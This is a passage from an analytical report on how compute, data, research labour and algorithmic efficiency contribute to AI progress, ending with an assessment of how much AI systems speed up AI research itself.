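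Running models for customers takes another large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of this, down from 44% a year earlier. After allowing for free users, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

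Final training runs are now small compared with the computing power that the companies have. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do the 90-day run in about a day, if they could all work on one job.

### How fast compute and spending have grown

| What is growing | Growth per year |
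|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI (2026). The supercomputer figure comes from a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, which Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. The number of chips in each supercomputer and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

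Training compute has grown faster than supercomputers partly because training runs have become longer. Heffernan gives an Epoch AI breakdown for models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of chips by 1.4. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year. This is less than the fivefold annual growth since 2020, so the two figures don't describe quite the same models and years. Better utilisation would add little, since Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year, though it had estimates for just 22 models. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI warns that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if that trend ends.

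The fivefold trend also follows the largest models, which often aren't the best. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI found that most leading models of those years used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. OpenAI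 could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who looked only at final training runs would instead have seen compute fall over the same period.

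The measured growth of AI hardware also depends on the unit used. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates, says that the world's installed AI chips could do 2.6 times as many 8-bit operations in mid-2026 as a year earlier. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which Nvidia's newer chips improved. The 4.6 figure is a calculated potential, and in a test with one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half its calculated speed.

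Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which also thinks most AI compute goes to uses other than frontier AI. This makes capital spending a poor measure of how much compute the leading developers get. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from other companies, so adding their rent to the cloud companies' capital spending counts the same chips twice.

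Contracts give some idea of future compute. Anthropic has signed deals worth roughly $800 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count, running as late as 2036. But that total mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. Either side can also end the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027. A company's losses are an even worse guide to its spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose mainly because Anthropic's own valuation had risen.

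### Data

Researchers usually measure the amount of data in tokens. *Notable AI Models*, by cheptsov, links to 2024 findings from Epoch AI that language model datasets double about every eight months, or grow 2.8-fold a year. Developers often don't publish the size of their datasets, so analysts sometimes estimate it from the training compute and the number of parameters. If a model has 500 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the first formula gives 20 trillion tokens.

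That calculation gives the number of tokens the model processed in training, which may be more than the number in the dataset. A developer that trains on 5 trillion tokens four times uses as much compute as one that trains on 20 trillion once, but has a quarter of the data. It helps to report the two numbers separately.

A token count also gives spam the same weight as a good textbook. Researchers can compare the quality of two datasets by training identical small models on equal amounts of each, then testing which model does better. The result depends on the test, since a dataset full of computer code will help most with programming. This makes it hard to track data quality over many years in a single series.

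Synthetic data, which AI models generate, makes counting harder still. A developer can produce almost any number of tokens this way, limited mainly by the quality of the model that writes them and the compute it uses. Some of that compute may belong to a competitor. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's training compute doesn't include the compute Anthropic used to create Claude.

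For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks and a way to score attempts at them. Tasks have no standard unit, and one difficult programming project may be more useful for training than thousands of school mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of such tasks, or of good text for pre-training, could limit how fast training grows.

### Research labour

The simplest measure of research labour is headcount, but it requires deciding whom to include. An engineer who keeps the chips running may matter as much to a new model as someone who designs the network. Headcount also leaves out AI agents, which now do some of the work.

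Brundage suggested weighting years of work by quality. Economists often use pay for this, on the assumption that people who earn more produce more. If senior researchers earn three times as much as junior ones, a year of work by a team of 10 seniors and 30 juniors counts as 60 years of junior work. In AI, pay also reflects competition for a few well-known people and the value of company shares, so a rise in pay may not mean that researchers have become more productive.

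Publication records go back further than company data and are easy to count. But companies keep much of their best work secret, and papers reflect both the effort put into research and its results. Using papers to measure both would make effort appear to explain results perfectly, because the two measures would be the same. Funding figures combine labour and compute. Tom's Hardware reports that most of Anthropic's research spending goes to compute, so treating all of it as labour would overstate the labour input.

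Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure hardware and human work together over five decades. For hardware, they divided American investment in computers by the price of computing speed, added up the results over the years and subtracted depreciation. For labour, they used the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They then combined the two in a standard economic formula:

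Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is hardware, L is labour and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponents are elasticities, meaning that 1% more hardware raises output by about 0.2% and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.8%. Douglas and Verstyuk based them on the share of income that goes to employees in American research and development companies, about 80%, rather than estimating them from AI data. This share equals the exponent for labour if markets are competitive.

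If hardware doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten. With the same number of researchers, output then doubles over the decade (32^0.2 = 2), as the numbers of AI papers and patents roughly did. The formula fitted patents best (R² = 0.93) and papers nearly as well (0.88). It was a worse fit (0.73) for an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers.

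The inputs are too broad because they cover all American computing. This wouldn't matter if AI's share of computing had stayed constant, because A would absorb the difference. But Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which suggests that AI's share of the hardware rose a lot. The share of computer scientists who work on AI has probably risen too. The formula would therefore understate the growth of both inputs in the years when AI improved fastest. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that faster growth in AI hardware could explain part of the gap for benchmarks. Also, series that rise steadily for decades often fit each other well, so the R² values don't show that the formula is right.

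### What companies don't disclose

The most serious gap is training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. OpenAI has published no reliable figure for GPT-6 Astra, and no other reliable figure is public, so nobody outside the company can check Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic has given only an upper limit, and only for some models. Its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) in December 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Anthropic later confirmed that this limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

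The statement is informative because the limit is only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. But "most" allows exceptions, and a reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could be above the limit. An analyst can't plot the models below the limit either, since a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP and one that took 9 × 10²⁵ would both fit the statement.

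No leading company publishes a full split of its spending between compute, data and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic released a snapshot of how it allocates compute, but this didn't cover data or staff. Without figures over time for spending on staff and data, an analyst can't tell whether a company that doubled its research budget hired more people, bought more data or rented more chips.

Outside inspectors can see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

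## Estimating how much compute and algorithms each contribute

Katja Grace estimated in 2013 that algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the progress in several domains, and hardware for the rest. Many estimates for today's language models are close to that range, but they are so uncertain that algorithms could account for almost none of the recent progress or for most of it.

A planner would like to know which, because progress that comes from algorithms might survive a shortage of chips.

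### Effective compute and growth accounting

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and a developer can now match it with a quarter of that, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses 5 times as much compute as last year, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, has 15 times the effective compute. Its model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods and 15 times last year's FLOP.

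Growth accounting, a method from economics, divides this growth between its causes. Compute and efficiency multiply, so we can't simply split the 15 into a part for each. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71

Algorithms therefore account for 1.10/2.71, or 41%, of the growth, and compute for 59%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the share of algorithms rises to 53%. Ho and colleagues, who built the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, give an uncertainty range from no growth in efficiency to 50-fold growth a year, which corresponds to a share for algorithms of 0% to 71%.

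Algorithms' share of the growth also depends on how fast compute grows. The fivefold trend follows the largest models, but for most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute grew at most 1.6-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year over that period, algorithms account for about 80% of the growth. This share is higher than the earlier 53% only because compute grew more slowly, since both calculations assume that algorithms improved at the same rate.

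### Comparing models from different years

The best-known estimate comes from a study that Anson Ho and others published in 2024. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and used regression to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance had fallen by a factor of about 22,000, or close to threefold a year. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, gives a factor of only 32 over ten years.

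The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because compute grows while algorithms improve. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, while compute grows 4.5-fold, an increase of 1.5 in its natural logarithm. If each unit of log compute adds 0.17 to capability, compute accounts for about 0.25 of the yearly gain and algorithms for 0.30. If each unit adds 0.30, compute accounts for 0.45 and algorithms for only 0.10. When every model lies on the trend, both explanations fit equally well. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could cut the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

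To get around this, Ho and colleagues compared models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They used the formula

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k, the gain in capability from each unit of log compute, within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives exp(1.77), or about a sixfold gain in efficiency.

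| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth a year | 95% interval | Share of algorithms if compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× | 46% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× | 65% |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute then accounts for less of the gain in capability, so Δb is larger, and each unit of Δb is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, so the estimate of how much compute helps the whole industry is based on twelve models from one company.

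### Removing one innovation at a time

An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a system to see how much it matters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with older and newer versions of several components, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error on unseen text. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

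The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other studies' estimates for three improvements the experiments didn't cover (better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) brought the total to about 76. The 22,000 is still about 290 times as large.

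Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some inventions save more when the models are larger. They trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, they fitted

error = constant × (compute)^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The Transformer's advantage is how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to reach the same error. It is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute raises the advantage by a factor of about 1.9. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high error level. It was 29 times as efficient at a lower level that took the LSTM about 100 times as much compute to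 reach.

The components that developers had added to the Transformer since 2017 showed almost no such effect. An older Transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

A correction to how developers divide compute between adding parameters to a network and training it on more data also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, a study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. By its formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the older advice wastes more compute at larger scales, although nobody knows how many developers followed it.

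Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, these results give a total gain of about 3,360. Growth accounting works here too:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correct balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and its training run was tens of thousands of times smaller than the 2023 runs. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also tuned the LSTMs much less than the industry has tuned Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between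 the two architectures. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the estimate of that advantage in 2023 is little more than a rough guess.

### The compute needed for a fixed result

The simplest method is to take a result that an old model achieved and track how much compute is needed to match it in later years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later estimate for computer vision in general, a 2.5-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

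For language models, a convenient target is GPT-2's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach this loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They give this figure in a footnote without a source, and training time is a good substitute for compute only if the hardware and its utilisation stay the same. The Flash Attention technique, for example, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

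This method doesn't require an estimate of k. But it only works for results that an earlier model achieved, so it can't measure the efficiency gained in reaching a new level of capability. It also measures efficiency at the scale of the earlier model, where modern methods may improve it less than they do in a frontier run.

### Why the estimates disagree

Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The last column of this table shows the share of progress that comes from algorithms if compute grows fivefold a year and each rate holds at the frontier.

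| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth a year | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | pre-training | 2.1× | 32% |
| GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | pre-training | 2.5× | 36% |
| Ho's 2024 study, 2012–2023 | pre-training | 3× | 41% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | all training methods | 3.5× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | all training methods | 6× | 53% |
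| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training methods | 10× | 59% |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | all training methods, catching up | 16–60× | 63–72% |

The estimates disagree partly because the lower ones leave out post-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly important source of improvement. The lower estimates therefore don't count the roughly tenfold reduction in pre-training compute that reasoning methods allow.

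The gain from better algorithms also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by today's standards, the gain from 2012 to 2023 was only about 20-fold. That is less than chips improved over a decade, and far less than the 3,360-fold gain they estimate for a model at 2023 scale. A university group with a few chips therefore saw much slower algorithmic progress than a large company did.

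If savings depend on scale, the rate also depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. The 63% comes entirely from increasing compute, since no new algorithm is introduced during the series.

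MIRI's estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. MIRI fitted a line through the models that were most efficient for their time. Catch-up progress tends to be faster than progress at the frontier, because a company that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can often copy published methods. Frontier developers have to discover what works, and may choose the fastest way to a new capability over the one that uses the least compute. Ho and colleagues also found a difference, though a smaller one, with central estimates of sixfold a year for the most capable models and ninefold for the most efficient ones. MIRI's range of 16 to 60 is therefore useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model, but it would exaggerate the contribution of algorithms at the frontier.

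Catching up is easier still with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a smaller model trained on its answers matches its performance with 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who counts only the smaller run sees a 100-fold gain in efficiency, although that run would have been impossible without the larger one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason, but developers don't always disclose distillation. Models tuned to well-known tests would also look more efficient than they are.

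Better data can also look like better algorithms. If a developer removes spam from its training text and then needs half the compute, measured algorithmic efficiency doubles, even though the code is the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". The evidence on pre-training data is mixed. A 2024 study claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own filtered dataset, but most of the older web datasets it compared were within a factor of three of each other. The source of these gains matters for forecasts, because Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably gives a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep producing new data for post-training.

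Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, points out that three well-known figures imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. But one is the 2024 regression on pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running models. They measure different things, so their agreement does little to confirm any of them.

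### Production functions and scaling laws

Growth accounting doesn't explain where better algorithms come from. Economists would explain them with a production function, a formula that relates the output of research to inputs such as labour and hardware. Computer scientists more often use scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with compute while the method stays the same. The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers are scaling laws.

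Douglas and Verstyuk compared the two approaches. In their production function for AI research, the elasticity of output with respect to hardware is 0.2, while the scaling laws they reviewed mostly have exponents between 0.05 and 0.15. They consider these numbers remarkably similar and take this as support for their model.

That support is weak, because the two exponents apply to different outputs. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute lowers a model's error by about 21%. With an elasticity of 0.2, ten times as much hardware gives a research field 58% more output, such as papers or patents. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the two exponents needn't be equal. They also say that 0.2 may be too high, because it includes everything other than labour. They mention a study of reinforcement learning with a scaling exponent as high as 0.6.

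A scaling law can help a developer predict what a larger training run will achieve with its current method, but it can't predict the invention of a new method like the Transformer. A production function includes the people who invent such methods, but its results depend heavily on the elasticities.

Suppose an AI company's research staff grows 2.5-fold a year and its compute fourfold. With elasticities of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, labour contributes 0.8 × ln 2.5 = 0.73 and compute 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.28, so researchers account for 73% of the growth in research output. But those elasticities describe American research and development in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If companies spend their money efficiently, the elasticity of labour is also about a third, and researchers account for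 25% of the growth.

### What a share says about causes

Efficiency is usually measured as a residual, the growth left after subtracting the effect of compute. Economists measure productivity the same way. The residual includes the effects of new algorithms, better data and undisclosed distillation, plus any error in the estimate of k. A 41% share for algorithms therefore doesn't mean that researchers' ideas caused 41% of the progress.

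Nor does it mean that 41% of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because the two causes may depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues show why with two simple formulas for capability, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Under the second formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 under either formula, so the historical record would look the same. If T then stays at 100 while A rises to 1,000, capability rises to 100,000 under the first formula but stays at 10,000 under the second.

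Compute showed no sign of slowing in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that spending on it was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But suppose growth in training compute fell from fivefold a year to twofold. If efficiency kept growing threefold, effective compute would grow 6-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and progress, measured as the logarithm of effective compute, would slow by about a third. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would slow by 59%, which is compute's share of progress in growth accounting.

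The loss would be greater if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a developer whose compute had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of 20 from algorithms by 2023 instead of 3,360, or 37% as much on a logarithmic scale. If the same proportion held in future, efficiency with fixed compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and total progress would slow by 85%. This is only a rough illustration, because it relies on the extrapolation from very small models and on one past change of design, and the next change may be different.

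A shortage of compute could also make new algorithms harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An algorithm that helps only at large scale may look no better than the existing method in a small experiment, or even worse, and a developer without spare chips might abandon it.

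On the other hand, developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with ever more chips has little reason to perfect small training runs. If compute became scarce for years, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of it, as university groups already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how well they would succeed, because the leading developers have had more compute almost every year.

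## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI models now write much of the code behind their successors and help run the experiments, so some of the improvement in algorithms may come from AI itself. This creates a feedback loop in which better models help produce better algorithms, which are then used to build better models. Most technologies have such loops without runaway growth (engineers use computers to design computer chips, for example). Researchers therefore need to know how strong the loop is, not just that it exists.

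People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

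### When the loop sustains itself

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and N the amount by which A rises in a year. Efficiency then grows at the rate N/A. When A rises by 1% and staff and chips stay constant, this rate goes up only if N rises by more than 1%.

A higher A affects N in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries change how hard the next ones are. They may give researchers new tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. Call this elasticity e₁, so that a 1% rise in A changes N by e₁%. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which need ever more research effort to keep up a steady pace. The other effect goes through AI. A 1% rise in A raises C by e₂%, and a 1% rise in C raises N by e₃%, so N rises by e₂ × e₃%. Adding the two effects gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

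e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Suppose e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 2 and e₃ is 0.2. Then e₁ + e₂e₃ is 0.8, so when efficiency doubles, the flow of improvements rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Because the flow less than doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the one before. If AI becomes more useful in research and e₃ rises to 0.35, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before.

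A new model could therefore double the pace of progress once without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. The pace would keep rising only if the faster progress improved AI enough to speed up research further.

### How much help would be enough

Nobody has measured e₃ directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead worked out how large AI's contribution would have to be, using the ECI to measure capability. They combined staff, experiments and AI agents into one quantity, research effort, and rearranged the condition:

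return to research × gain in effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln A > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The last factor is about 6.5, based on the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute and the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. The gain in research effort per ECI point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

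Making a model one ECI point better takes roughly 15% more efficiency. If the better model then raises research effort by 15%, researchers can find the next 15% just as quickly, and if it raises effort by more, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 is one ECI point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

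The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also applies only to labour, which is one part of research effort. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is a third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per point.

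The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that range from about twofold to tenfold a year or more. This table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year:

| Efficiency growth a year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a 9% gain per point is already enough. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

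Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over this period but was getting stronger. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They seem right that the loop is getting stronger, but the inputs are too uncertain to tell from the comparison of 9% with 15% which side of the threshold the industry is on.

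### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities can fall when one input runs short, and the most disputed case is chips for experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that the direct effect alone is too weak for AI research to accelerate, but they think automated researchers could make up the shortfall even with a fixed number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, also in 2025, asked whether a shortage of compute would prevent this.

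How much AI speeds up AI research depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labour while its chips stay the same. If the elasticity of research output with respect to labour stays at a third, output rises 2.2-fold. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the chips are already fully used, output doesn't rise at all.

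Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by looking at how companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments must use more compute as the largest models grow. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and experiments must keep pace to be useful, chips that could run 100 experiments last year can run only 20 this year, but they can still run 100 if small experiments remain informative.

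The need for human judgment could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. AI agents may write and test code quickly but lack "taste", the judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and research would then have to wait for people to make those decisions. More capable AI may also require data that faster research doesn't produce, or more training compute if the new algorithms work only at a larger scale.

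AI may also help with only some of the algorithms involved in building a model, which would produce a growth spurt. If a training run consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that process 100 times as efficient lowers the total only to $50.5 million. Some processes also have a limit on how efficient they can become. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how good the AI that rewrites it is.

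A company can also speed up by spending its growing revenue on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic loop too but leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower.

### Asking people how much faster they are

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask the people who use AI. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

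Taken at face value, this doubling would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration at the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But the 12-fold figure comes largely from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had put little effort into their answers, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions.

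*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. For instance, if faster engineering speeds up algorithmic progress by 25%, and algorithms account for 70% of all progress, the overall pace rises by 17.5%.

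### Counting code and completed tasks

Companies can count what AI produces instead of relying on people's opinions. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

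Neither number measures how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of her time writing code, and AI cuts this to almost nothing. AI then writes nearly all her code, but she finishes her work only 1.4 times as fast. Line counts may also be inflated, because AI may use more lines to do the same job or write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Anthropic's automation index is meant to cover research as a whole. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Like the share of code written by AI, the index measures who does the work. If people could have done the same projects almost as quickly, Claude's share could be large even if the gain in speed was small.

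Tests on research tasks show more directly what AI can do alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researcher 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

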